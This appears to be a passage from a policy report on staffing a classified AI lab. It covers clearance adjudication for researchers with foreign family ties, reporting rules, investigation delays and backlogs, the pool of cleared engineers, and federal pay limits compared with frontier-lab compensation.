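A week earlier Harvey had decided the case of an electrical engineer with American, Israeli and Russian citizenship, in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962* (2026). The man had served in the Israeli army reserve until 2006 and had renewed his Israeli passport in 2023. He expected about $494,000 from private Israeli retirement accounts and spoke every week with his parents and sister in Israel. The government's lawyer argued that the interests America currently shares with Israel did not reduce the risk. Harvey disagreed, reasoning that Israeli officials would not coerce the man because doing so would endanger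 their country's close relationship with the United States. He resolved every concern about Israel in the man's favor.

He still refused the clearance because he gave more weight to the man's in-laws in Russia than to his extended family, past army service and half a million dollars in Israel. The man had not visited Russia since 2007, but his wife spoke to her father about once a week, and her parents, both retired, lived mainly on a Russian government pension.

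Judges sometimes grant clearances to people with family in China, but the government can appeal, and recently won two such appeals. In December 2025 a judge cleared a man whose Chinese-born wife had become an American citizen and had not been back to China in more than a decade. The Appeal Board reversed the decision about eleven weeks later, in *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026). The wife had cut her video calls with her parents from one every week or two to about one a month, which the judge considered minimal contact. The board gave the change little weight because she had made it to help her husband keep his job. It also faulted the judge for ignoring two cousins she had grown up with "as sisters".

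The other reversal, in *ISCR Case No. 24-00750* (2025), involved a man from Hong Kong who had served eight years in the US military reserves. His mother was a nurse and his father an entrepreneur. The judge cleared him partly because his parents could move to Britain. The board called such a move speculative and said an applicant with relatives in Hong Kong now has to meet the standard for China. His reserve service did not outweigh the concern about his parents.

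Long residence in the United States may not be enough to get a clearance either. In *ISCR Case No. 16-03625* (2018), a judge refused a clearance to a man who had lived in the country since 1985 and been a citizen since 1998. He visited his father and two sisters in China almost every year.

DOHA has approved people with relatives in dangerous places. In one case, it ruled in favor of an applicant with ties to Afghanistan, though the decision covered access to sensitive information, not classified information (Department of Defense, 2017).

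### How a country's record raises the burden

Harvey's decision treats Israel and Russia differently because of an Appeal Board rule that applicants with relatives in a hostile country have a "very heavy burden" of showing that those ties pose no threat. The board counts China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as hostile because Congress has named them in law, and it can add any country whose policies consistently threaten American security.

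The government's lawyers show what a country does by submitting official reports, which judges can accept without further proof. In the mechanical engineer's case, the reports stated that about 80% of federal economic espionage prosecutions involve conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade secret theft cases have some link to China. They also stated that AI is one of China's priorities and that China almost certainly aims to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. An applicant from an AI lab would have trouble arguing that China had no interest in her work.

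Those percentages partly reflect where investigators look. They measure how often China is the suspected beneficiary when prosecutors bring a case, not how likely an engineer with parents in China is to give way to pressure. The Appeal Board does not require evidence of how likely that is. It reasons that even a person of excellent character might put a parent's safety first.

India is not on the list of hostile countries, so an engineer with parents in Hyderabad would have an easier case. Officials would still examine the parents' jobs, any links to the Indian government and India's record of intelligence gathering. A country's friendly relations with Washington don't guarantee that an applicant with ties there will be cleared. In February 2026 the Appeal Board reversed a clearance granted to an applicant with connections to Taiwan, according to the decision in the mechanical engineer's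 case.

### Facts common among AI researchers

For researchers with parents in China, the most reliable remedy in these decisions is for the parents to move to the United States. Adult citizens can sponsor their parents for green cards outside the annual limits, so a naturalized researcher could avoid the long queues that employees face. Many parents will not want to leave home. Researchers are unlikely to help their case by calling their parents less often, especially if they start this after applying.

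**Chinese co-authors.** A co-author a researcher met twice at conferences probably counts as a casual contact. A former adviser in Beijing with whom she still writes papers and exchanges family news is harder to explain, particularly if his university does military research. The Pentagon applies a similar distinction when it funds unclassified research. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that officials can't deny an academic money solely for co-authoring with a scientist in China and must also examine the academic's funding and affiliations. Clearance adjudicators don't have to follow those rules and can be stricter.

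China's government recruits scientists abroad through programs such as Qiming, sometimes with salaries or research funds. Past payments could raise concerns about both foreign influence and foreign preference, since the researcher may have worked for a foreign government's benefit. A small grant that ended before the researcher became a citizen would be easier to defend than a continuing contract. Hiding either could be enough to get the application denied. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to federal investigators about his part in a Chinese talent program.

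**Foreign investments and property.** Adjudicators consider whether an investment is large enough to influence its owner. A researcher with several million dollars of her American employer's stock can argue that a $50,000 stake in a Singapore startup is too small to influence her. A seat on the startup's board is a bigger problem because she would keep working with foreign colleagues. Owning property abroad can also add to a concern about relatives there. In *ISCR Case No. 17-02359* (2018), a judge denied a clearance to an applicant who had both family and an apartment in China.

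**A second passport** is now among the easier facts to deal with. ClearanceJobs' *ODNI Updates Foreign Passport Policy* (2017) explains that Directive 4 let clearance holders across the government keep foreign passports and use them within limits, as people with SCI access already could. A French-American researcher must disclose her French passport and use her American one to enter and leave the United States. Applicants can satisfy officials about foreign preference and still lose their cases because of relatives, as happened to the engineer with three citizenships and, in *ISCR Case No. 11-05102* (2012), to an applicant with contacts in China.

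### Reporting after the clearance

Once cleared, employees have to keep reporting their foreign ties under ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2017). The duties depend on the clearance.

| Who reports | Foreign ties they must report |
|---|---|
| Everyone with a clearance | Private foreign travel; contact with foreign intelligence; close continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and any contact in which they exchange personal information |
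| Secret, Confidential and L holders, in addition | Applying for or receiving another citizenship; applying for, holding or using a foreign passport |
| Top Secret and Q holders, in addition | All of the above, plus foreign businesses, bank accounts and property; voting in a foreign election; adopting a foreign child; a foreign roommate who stays more than 30 days |

Employees generally need approval before a private trip abroad, and the agency can refuse it. People with Top Secret or Q access must report any marriage or live-in partner, whatever the partner's nationality. Cleared staff must also report certain behavior by cleared colleagues, such as unexplained wealth or an unwillingness to follow security rules.

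These duties have applied to contractors since February 2021. According to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, the rule covers more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 sites, and the Pentagon recognized early that reporting each trip separately would be difficult.

The rules would be unusually intrusive at a frontier lab because Directive 3 defines a foreign national as anyone who is not a US citizen or national, which includes colleagues with green cards. If about 44% of a lab's technical staff are noncitizens, as in the earlier estimate, a cleared engineer may have to report close friends from her own team. If she has Top Secret access and shares a house with a Canadian colleague, she must report him as a foreign roommate. Each agency sets its own rules for contact at work.

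### How often officials refuse

No public figures appear to exist on how often officials refuse or revoke clearances because of foreign influence, or on how naturalized citizens fare compared with other applicants. ODNI has at times given Congress denial rates for individual intelligence agencies, but did not break them down by guideline. People in the clearance business often put the overall denial rate at a few percent, and debt is a much more common problem than foreign relatives.

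An overall refusal rate could be far too low for a lab with many immigrants. Suppose that 5% of all applicants have parents in China, and that officials refuse half of them but only 1% of everyone else. The overall refusal rate would be about 3.5%. At a lab where 20% of applicants had parents in China, it would be about 11%, even if officials treated each group the same way as before.

DOHA's decisions cover only disputed cases, so they are better evidence of how judges reason than of an ordinary applicant's chances. They leave out engineers whom adjudicators clear without objection and those who withdraw after receiving the statement of reasons. For example, a Chinese-born engineer whose parents have died, or live with her in California, may be cleared without a judge's review.

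### The charge of bias by national origin

Critics argue that the government treats people of Chinese origin as suspects. They often point to the China Initiative, a Justice Department program that began in 2018. Sternstein recounts that the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud under the program, and that prosecutors later dropped nearly all the charges. The Biden administration ended the program in 2022.

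Some lawyers think the China Initiative has returned without the name. Samson (2026), in *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*, reports that Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, called the current situation "China Initiative 2.0" at a June 2026 event and said that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges. Seth (2026), in *‘China Initiative 2.0’*, reports similar complaints from immigration lawyers and activists.

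These complaints concern investigations of academics and researchers, and they don't show that clearance adjudicators are biased. But an investigation that never leads to charges could still hurt an applicant, because adjudicators may rely on counterintelligence information and must resolve doubts against the applicant.

The government replies that it judges circumstances, not ancestry. Directive 4 forbids discrimination by national origin, and DOHA's judges state that refusing a clearance is not a judgment of the person's loyalty. The recent decisions partly support this. The man who lost his clearance over his wife's family spoke no Chinese, and the mechanical engineer's Chinese in-laws stopped being a problem once they lived in America.

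The government also has reason to consider which country is involved. In June 2026, prosecutors said that fake consulting companies had persuaded American officials to sell sensitive information, a scheme US officials attributed to China (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*). The case is weaker support for the rule on relatives, because the companies offered money and could have approached a clearance holder with no family abroad.

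In practice, though, the rule comes close to a test of origin for many immigrants. Most people with parents in China were born there, and their own good conduct can't change where their parents live. DOHA accepted that the mechanical engineer was honest, talented and attached to the United States, but still denied the clearance. The government could answer this criticism better if it published refusal rates by the country where applicants' relatives live, and evidence on how often foreign governments have used relatives to coerce clearance holders.

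Just Security proposes that private labs adapt Directive 4 when they vet staff for their most sensitive jobs, and judge them by their contacts and conduct instead of their nationality. A lab that also copied DOHA's "very heavy burden" would exclude many of the Chinese researchers it wanted to keep.

The concern about foreign ties also affects Americans by birth. The Star's *Will China travel hurt US students' careers?* (2026) reports that worries about future clearances are discouraging some young Americans from studying in China. Travel alone does not disqualify anyone, but students who avoid China because of this worry will know less about Chinese AI.

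### Appeals and their limit

A contractor's employee who receives a statement of reasons can answer in writing and choose between a hearing and a decision based on the documents. At a hearing, the employee can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the government's evidence. The government must support any disputed facts with "substantial evidence", which can be less than the evidence needed to show that they are more likely true than not. The employee must then prove that granting the clearance is clearly consistent with national security.

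Either side can take the judge's decision to the Appeal Board, which looks for errors of fact or law and does not rehear the case. An applicant who won before the judge can still lose on appeal. The board may find an error if the judge failed to apply the "very heavy burden" to an applicant with relatives in a hostile country, as it did in both recent China reversals. An applicant who loses can usually apply again after a year if an employer will sponsor them. For the mechanical engineer, a second attempt would make most sense if his parents had moved.

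Federal employees at an agency-run lab would have a different procedure. Under Clinton's 1995 order, they generally receive written reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, and an appeal to a panel that the agency head appoints. These panels publish far less than DOHA does, so outsiders can't easily check whether they treat similar applicants alike.

Courts offer little further help because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy refused him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the board that reviews federal firings, but the Supreme Court held that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures and could not review the reasons for the refusal. The justices wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance" and that officials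 should err "on the side of denials".

Lower courts have since applied *Egan* to many discrimination claims. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a suit by an FBI employee who said he lost his clearance partly because of his race and national origin. A court may still hear a complaint that officials broke their own procedures, but an applicant who won would normally get a new decision, not a clearance. A Chinese-born researcher who believed an adjudicator had refused her clearance out of prejudice would therefore have to persuade the executive branch to reverse its own decision.

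## How long investigations take and what a surge of applicants would do

For most eligible staff, delay is a bigger problem than refusal. A contractor's employee who applies for a Top Secret clearance waits about eight months on average for a decision. In March 2026, Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, said 98% of outcomes were favorable, according to the minutes of a committee where officials meet companies that hold classified contracts (NISPPAC, 2026). That figure includes reviews of people who already had clearances, and a lab with many immigrants would probably have a lower rate.

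### One case from sponsorship to access

Suppose a private lab wins a contract involving Top Secret data and nominates an engineer who is an American citizen. Her case has seven stages. The times for stages 2 to 4 are averages for contractors' staff that DCSA presented in September 2026, as reported by ClearanceJobs.

1. She fills out the questionnaire online. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that this usually takes 3 to 10 days, plus 2 to 5 more if the form needs correcting.
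2. The lab's security officer and the government check the form and open the case, which takes 20 days.
3. DCSA investigates for 97 days. Its staff check police, credit, school and employment records, interview the engineer, and talk to people who know her.
4. Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines and decide, which takes 126 days.
5. If the job involves SCI, the agency responsible for that material has to approve her separately. Some intelligence agencies also require a polygraph test.
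6. She signs a nondisclosure agreement, attends a security briefing and starts the classified work.
7. Automated systems keep checking records such as arrests and debts for as long as she holds the clearance. Officials call this continuous vetting.

Stages 2 to 4 add up to 243 days, so an engineer who submitted her form on January 4, 2027 could expect a decision in early September. A Secret clearance takes 197 days, 117 of them in adjudication.

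Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation partly because DCSA, as it cleared its backlog of investigations, sent adjudicators cases faster than they could decide them. In March 2026, NISPPAC heard that the adjudication backlog had reached 3,000 Top Secret-level cases and 9,000 Secret-level cases.

The 243 days do not include the fifth stage. Companies have complained for over a year about slow approvals for SCI. An Air Force pilot program cut approval time by 60–80% and recovered about $100 million a year in lost work, but the other services had not adopted it by March.

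### Where foreign ties add time

Relatives or past homes abroad can slow a case at almost every stage, though no agency appears to publish how long the delays are. The applicant takes longer to complete the form and has more names and dates to get wrong. An investigator can confirm an address in Sunnyvale from records and a conversation with a neighbor. To confirm one in Zurich, DCSA may need help from officials overseas or from someone now in the US who knew the applicant there. It may never get reliable confirmation of an address in Shanghai.

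Past residence abroad should delay fewer naturalized researchers than one might expect. Applicants list their homes and jobs for the past ten years, and because naturalization takes so long, most naturalized citizens spent much of that time in the United States. An American who has just returned from five years at a London lab could face a longer delay.

Relatives are a more common cause of delay because an applicant's ties to them continue. Adjudicators may send the applicant written questions about them. If officials intend to refuse the clearance, lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals first check the statement of reasons. They finish 95% of these checks in under 45 days, and over a recent year they rejected 90 of 1,024 statements as factually or legally inaccurate. The applicant's reply, any hearing and any appeal come after that, so a disputed case can easily take more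 than a year.

### Average times, slow cases and targets

The newest government-wide figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026, from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform. The report's categories also include some positions of public trust that don't require a clearance.

| Measure | Secret level | Top Secret level |
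|---|---|---|
| Investigation, average of all cases | 57 days | 82 days |
| Investigation, fastest 90% | 49 days | 67 days |
| Investigation, remaining 10% (calculated) | About 130 days | About 220 days |
| Target for investigations, all cases | 15 days | 45 days |
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | 85 days | 148 days |
| Target for the whole process | 40 days | 75 days |
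| Whole process, contractors, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

The third row is calculated from the first two. If 90% of Top Secret-level investigations averaged 67 days and all of them averaged 82, the remaining 10% must have averaged about 217 days, or seven months, before adjudication began. Applicants with complicated lives abroad are probably overrepresented in that 10%.

For two decades, agencies reported only the fastest 90% of cases, a practice Congress established in 2004. The Performance Accountability Council switched to all cases in 2026, so the newest averages look worse than older ones even where nothing has slowed down. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* gives slightly looser targets for investigations, 20 and 60 days, which agencies are also missing.

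Older figures are also unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 42 statistics on processing times from 2024 and found 36 inaccurate. Most of the errors came from DCSA, which had removed the slowest tenth of cases at each stage instead of the slowest tenth overall. As a result, many of the times published from 2020 to 2024 were too short. DCSA corrected its method starting in fiscal 2025.

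### The backlog since 2018

DCSA had about 121,000 investigations open in mid-2026, a sixth of the record 725,000 open in April 2018. The older total included periodic reinvestigations of people who already had clearances, so the real improvement is somewhat smaller. Top Secret investigations once averaged 411 days. By early 2020 the average had fallen to 79, according to ClearanceJobsBlog's *Background Investigations*.

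Federal News Network's *DCSA ‘tiger team’ digs into growing background investigations backlog* reports that the inventory of pending investigations was back to nearly 300,000 by the end of fiscal 2024, and that Top Secret investigations were taking 169 days. DCSA set up a team to find faster ways of working. By January 2026 the inventory had fallen to about 100,000, the lowest ever, according to the acting director's testimony to Congress, *Overbaugh Written Statement* (Overbaugh, 2026). Weaker federal hiring in 2025 may also have helped.

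The inventory has grown again since then. Demand for new investigations rose in February, and continuous vetting also produces follow-up work. A broader count that appears to include this work exceeded 152,000 cases by mid-2026. A government AI lab that opened in 2018 would have faced a much longer wait than one opened in early 2026, and a lab planned for 2028 can't assume that today's wait times will last.

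### Trusted Workforce 2.0 and its late computer system

In 2018 the government began a reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 to speed up vetting and make it more consistent between agencies. Its biggest completed change is continuous vetting, which has replaced the practice of reinvestigating people every few years. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026.

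Continuous vetting catches problems sooner but creates more work. *Personnel Vetting*, GAO's testimony on the reform (Czyz, 2026), reports that alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 by mid-2025. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can block an employee's move to another program, and that companies have no reliable estimate of how long DCSA will take to resolve one.

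Much of the rest of the reform depends on a computer system called National Background Investigation Services (NBIS). The Pentagon began developing it in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024, the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and the older systems, and it projects spending another $2.2 billion through 2031. It now plans to complete development in fiscal 2027 and the wider reform in fiscal 2028. Czyz testified that the schedule was still unreliable, partly because DCSA had not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late.

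Some parts already work. Applicants can track their cases online, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies use software to approve simple cases automatically. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency to investigate under the new standards. A simpler questionnaire is replacing the old forms, but DCSA collected only a few hundred of the new questionnaires from April to June.

DCSA has also begun using AI to make what an official called "little tiny decisions," which a person then reviews (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). The drop from months to hours can apply to only part of the process, since an average Top Secret investigation still took 82 days that spring. Software may help foreign-born researchers less than other applicants, because their cases more often depend on foreign records and an adjudicator's judgment.

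### Adding 5,000 people to the queue

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of how a new lab would affect waiting times:

waiting time in months = open cases ÷ cases closed per month

In fiscal 2025 DCSA conducted about 992,500 full investigations, according to Overbaugh: 142,800 at the Top Secret level, 426,400 at the Secret level and 423,300 for other government jobs. That is about 82,700 a month. Dividing the 121,000 open cases by that rate gives a wait of 1.46 months, or 44 days.

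If a group of labs submitted 5,000 citizens for clearances on the same day, the inventory would rise to 126,000 and the wait to 46 days. Even if only the staff who handle Top Secret cases could take them, at about 11,900 a month, the extra work would add only about 13 days.

The same 5,000 applicants would cause much longer delays at a small office. Suppose a special unit closes 300 cases a month and has 600 open, so a new applicant waits two months. After the labs' applications arrive, it has 5,600 open. The applicant in the middle of the new group waits more than 10 months, and the last waits almost 19. To finish everyone in six months, the unit would have to close about 930 cases a month, or about three times its usual number.

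A lab could face such a bottleneck at several points, even if DCSA did all the investigations. Intelligence agencies have a limited number of polygraph examiners, and the Energy Department has limited counterintelligence staff to review dual citizens. The lab's own security office might never have submitted more than a few forms a week.

An agency can have many hires waiting for clearance even when the national inventory is low. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had about 250 in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). MeriTalk describes them as waiting for "final steps" that include clearances, so vetting may not explain the whole delay.

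The more people a project needs, the more likely it is that a slow investigation will delay one of them. If a project needs ten particular engineers and each has a 10% chance of being among the slow cases, the chance that at least one is slow is 65%. If ties abroad raise each engineer's chance to 30%, the chance of at least one slow case rises to 97%. A lab could begin with nine engineers unless the tenth is the only one who understands the training system.

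Accrediting a building for classified work may take even longer than clearing the staff. Industry representatives told NISPPAC that accreditation takes 12 to 18 months. A lab without an accredited building could therefore have most of its staff cleared before they had anywhere to do classified work.

### Shortcuts and their risks

The quickest way to give a citizen access is an interim clearance, which officials can grant after reviewing the form and a few important records, while the full investigation continues. Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA was expanding interim Secret clearances and would use automated rules to grant them. Under the industrial security rule, an interim Secret clearance does not cover SCI, Restricted Data or communications security information. An engineer with parents in China would probably not get an interim clearance, because her form would show a concern that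 adjudicators need time to resolve.

Agencies can also let new employees start before vetting ends, through a preliminary determination. These determinations took an average of 24 days for high-risk jobs and 11 for moderate-risk ones in mid-2026. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. Starting work this way doesn't by itself give an employee access to classified information, so these figures don't measure how long a lab would need to staff a classified project.

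Early access risks admitting people whom a full investigation would disqualify. *Government Accountability Office breaks tradition to name security clearance process*, a 2018 news story, describes a Pentagon finding that 165 defense contractors had worked for years before officials discovered disqualifying problems such as felonies. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, September 2026) reports similar findings by an inspector general, which the Department of Homeland Security disputed. Neither account shows that people with interim clearances leak more secrets. But quick checks are best at finding arrests and debts, so they could miss someone working for a foreign intelligence service who has neither.

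The government can instead move a lab's cases to the front of the line. DCSA did something similar for urgent work during the 2025 government shutdown, when it resumed contractors' cases for "excepted activities" after pausing contractors' cases (DCSA, *Some industry personnel and security clearances to resume*, 2025). Putting 5,000 lab applicants first would delay everyone else by only a couple of days on average. The lab's applicants would spend less time in the queue, but investigators would still have to wait for foreign records and for people to return their calls.

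Accepting an existing clearance is much faster, taking about two days on average within the Pentagon. Moves between agencies can be harder because some agencies distrust others' vetting. GAO recommended that the Director of National Intelligence address the causes of that mistrust, and ExecutiveGov reports that the computer systems for sharing clearances were still among GAO's priorities for the director's office in June 2026. Many lab researchers have never had a clearance, so they could not use this faster process.

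A dedicated vetting team could learn what a normal AI career looks like and stop treating every foreign co-author as unusual. But it would need enough staff to avoid becoming like the small unit in the example above. Staffing it from DCSA would slow other cases, and new investigators need training. Pressure for speed can also reduce quality. In 2014 the Justice Department accused USIS, then the government's largest background-check contractor, of submitting at least 665,000 investigations without properly reviewing them. USIS settled the case the next year.

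A lab that needs to hire quickly would probably do best with priority handling for everyone, interim clearances for people with simple cases, and extra adjudicators to prevent a backlog of finished investigations. The vetting help that NSPM-11 offers companies might also reveal difficult cases before a contract begins.

### Work during the wait

Uncleared staff can do any unclassified work if they meet the export control and site access rules that apply. They can write training code on an open network, test models on public data, study published methods, and build tools that cleared colleagues later move to the classified system. They can't check how those tools perform there, so a cleared engineer has to describe any fault to them without revealing classified details. This works for a general software library but is much harder for a model trained on intercepted communications.

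At a private lab, the number of researchers who can keep working depends heavily on when classification begins. If officials classify the main model's weights on the day they sign the contract, every researcher without a clearance has to stop using them immediately. If officials start with one small classified project, sponsor clearances for the people it needs, and extend classification as clearances arrive, most of the staff can keep working. The weights would have less protection in the meantime, and noncitizens would still lose access in the end.

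An agency-run lab would have more trouble because its recruits may not have started work yet. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified candidates have given up on government jobs because of vetting. An AI researcher with offers from several companies seems especially unlikely to wait eight months. The agency could hire her for unclassified work first, but it would need enough of that work to keep her interested, and she might still not get the clearance.

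## Whether people who already hold clearances could staff the lab

A government AI lab could avoid most of the wait for clearances by hiring people who already have them. Millions of Americans do, and the Pentagon usually accepts an existing clearance within days. These people could fill most of the jobs in computing infrastructure, security and deployment. But probably no more than a few hundred of them have helped train a large AI model, and a federal agency could not pay those few nearly as much as frontier labs do.

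### How many people have clearances

The law, as published by FindLaw, requires the president to report the number of people who hold clearances to Congress by February 1 each year, by clearance level and separately for government employees and contractors. The public does not always see the report. The Federation of American Scientists (2018), a group that tracks government secrecy, described one that officials finished in October 2017 but held back because intelligence agencies disagreed about how sensitive its details were.

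The latest public count of clearance holders by both level and employer appears to be in ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020), which gives figures as of October 1, 2019.

| Employer | Eligible, any level | With access, any level | Eligible, Top Secret | With access, Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, including the military | 2,897,172 | 1,695,749 | 711,404 | 605,579 |
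| Contractors | 1,030,280 | 944,974 | 497,271 | 472,576 |
| Other | 316,485 | 309,033 | 175,385 | 173,803 |
| Total | 4,243,937 | 2,949,756 | 1,384,060 | 1,251,958 |

Most of the "other" group are government and contractor staff in a database that doesn't record who employs them. The total was well below the peak of 5.1 million in fiscal 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Newer figures are higher, but they count different things. GAO reports a "national security population" of about 5.4 million in October 2022, including people in sensitive jobs that may not involve classified information. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reads a Pentagon chart as showing about 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, of whom 2.2 to 2.4 million had access. That chart leaves out the NSA and three other intelligence agencies and includes people who have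 left their jobs but remain eligible. The Performance Accountability Council attributes the recent growth to a surge in hiring of military personnel and federal law enforcement officers, few of whom are likely to be AI engineers. All these counts could also contain errors, since GAO found that 63% of the 305 clearance statistics it checked were inaccurate or incomplete.

ClearanceJobs sees a large untapped pool in the more than 3 million people who are eligible for access to classified information but don't have it, and proposes a "Clearance Ready Reserve" to keep them in touch with employers. The expert reserve in NSPM-11 might do some of this. Judging by the 2019 count, the pool would probably be less useful to an AI lab than its size suggests. Of the 1.29 million people then eligible without access, 93% were in the government category, which includes the military, and only about 132,000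 were eligible at the Top Secret level.

### From Top Secret to model training

A lab that needed Top Secret clearances would start from a pool of 1.38 million people eligible at that level. ODNI doesn't count these people by occupation, so the other rows in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how quickly the number falls.

| Group | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for Top Secret (official, 2019) | 1,384,000 | 1,384,000 | 1,384,000 |
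| Work in computing or engineering (10%, 15%, 20%) | 138,000 | 208,000 | 277,000 |
| Have built machine learning systems (2%, 5%, 10% of those) | 2,800 | 10,400 | 28,000 |
| Have helped train a large model (1%, 2%, 5% of those) | 30 | 200 | 1,400 |

The high estimate is hard to believe. Perhaps a few thousand people in the world have worked on training frontier models, and most of them are at companies that did little classified work until recently.

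Nearly everyone in the last row already has a job. If a quarter of the 200 people in the middle group agreed to move, the lab would get about 50 people. Some of the 200 probably work at frontier labs already. If one of those labs came under government rules, the people it already employed would not add to its staff.

If the lab needed only Secret clearances, it could draw on all 4.2 million people. Applying the same percentages would raise the middle estimate to about 600. The true increase would probably be smaller because a larger share of people with Secret clearances are in the military.

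### What a clearance adds to pay

The main surveys of cleared workers' pay come from recruiters. ClearanceJobs' *The 2026 Security Clearance Compensation Report* (2026) found that average total pay rose almost 6% in 2025, to $126,125. People with a Pentagon Secret clearance averaged $107,439, those with Top Secret $126,839, and those with Top Secret and SCI access $139,261. Holders of intelligence agency clearances averaged $165,063. People who had passed a polygraph earned about $30,000 more than those who had not taken one.

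In the ClearanceJobs survey, people with SCI access earned about 30% more than people with Secret clearances, but much of that difference may have other causes. Many SCI jobs are near Washington, where pay is higher, and they may go to more experienced people. The survey also has no real comparison group of uncleared workers. The closest is people in "public trust" jobs, who averaged $103,192, only 4% less than people with Secret clearances. ClearanceJobs also has a commercial interest in the subject because it makes money by connecting employers with cleared workers.

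Even if the clearance accounted for the whole 30%, it would matter little in this market. Senior engineers in the survey, with at least ten years' experience, averaged $150,651. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic spends more than $100,000 per employee every month, or more than $1.2 million a year.

### What the government can pay

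Congress caps most civil service salaries at $197,200 in 2026. The Office of Personnel Management can approve up to $253,100, the official rate for a cabinet secretary, for at most 800 jobs across the government that agencies show to be critical. Higher salaries need the president's approval. A separate limit generally holds a year's total pay, including bonuses, to the same $253,100. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has one of the most generous special authorities and can pay a handful of experts about $380,000. Direct-hire authority, which many agencies have for technical jobs, lets them skip much of the usual competition between applicants but doesn't raise the pay limits.

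These caps don't apply to a contractor's staff. In recent years, Lawrence Livermore has advertised salaries of roughly $150,000 to $260,000 for experienced machine learning staff. Under contracts that cover a company's costs, the government still limits how much of each employee's pay it will reimburse. In 2025 the limit was about $671,000, but exceptions were available for scientists and engineers, and a company could pay more from its own profits.

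Suppose a senior research engineer, a US citizen, is choosing where to work.

| Employer | Yearly pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Typical cleared employer | $151,000 | Survey average for senior engineers |
| Federal agency, ordinary job | $197,000 | Legal maximum |
| National laboratory | $230,000 | Assumed, from advertised ranges |
| Federal agency, critical job | $253,000 | Maximum without the president's approval |
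| Frontier lab | $1.2 million | Anthropic's average cost per employee |

Over three years, she would earn about $3 million less in the ordinary agency job than at the frontier lab. The lab's average pay is only a rough guide to her own offer, because it covers sales and office staff as well as researchers, a few very large packages could be raising it, and much of it may be company shares whose value could fall. But even at half that average, she would earn three times the agency's ordinary maximum.

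Some people would accept the pay cut. Early employees of frontier labs may already have made enough money to spend a few years in public service, and others would value work they could do nowhere else. An agency could recruit a few well-known researchers this way, but it would have more trouble hiring the hundred engineers to work under them, especially younger ones who have not yet made their money.

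The pay gap would also make it hard for an agency to train its own experts. A cleared engineer earning $151,000 who learned to train large models could make about eight times as much by leaving. Frontier labs would have extra reason to hire her if they were expanding their classified work.

The pay law is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Raising the pay of 200 engineers from the ordinary cap to $1.2 million would cost about $200 million a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion over several years. A government that could afford a frontier lab's computers could also afford its salaries. But an agency-run lab would need new authority from Congress to pay salaries that high, while a private lab could keep paying its staff as it does now.

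Location would also make recruiting harder. Virginia, Maryland and Washington, DC account for 38% of the cleared workers in the ClearanceJobs survey and California for 6%, while most frontier labs have their main offices in or near San Francisco. A lab near Washington would have to persuade model researchers to move, and one in California would have to persuade cleared workers to move. Remote work is a poor solution for classified jobs. A rural site could be even harder to staff. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball predicts that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

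### Which jobs cleared people could fill

Computing infrastructure is probably the easiest area to staff. Lawrence Livermore runs El Capitan, a supercomputer with more than 40,000 processors that it uses for classified nuclear weapons work. The people who maintain it know how to keep a large machine running when some of its parts fail every day. The big cloud companies also employ cleared engineers to run separate data centers for the intelligence agencies. Both groups would have to learn how a long AI training run differs from a physics simulation, but they could do that on the job.

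Many cleared people also work in security, though agencies already compete for them. CISA, for example, is rebuilding its workforce after cuts in 2025, and DiMolfetta reports that it is prioritizing operational teams and regional staff. The same cuts put some experienced people on the job market.

Cleared people may be better at evaluating models than anyone a frontier lab could hire. Only a nuclear weapons specialist can reliably tell whether a model's answer about bomb design is both correct and secret. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency began testing Anthropic's Claude models in a Top Secret setting in 2024 and later gave the company a list of warning signs. Anthropic still needed engineers who understood the model to turn that list into a filter.

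Cleared software engineers can also deploy a finished model, connecting it to an agency's databases and training analysts to use it. They would need help from the model's developers when it behaved in ways they could not explain.

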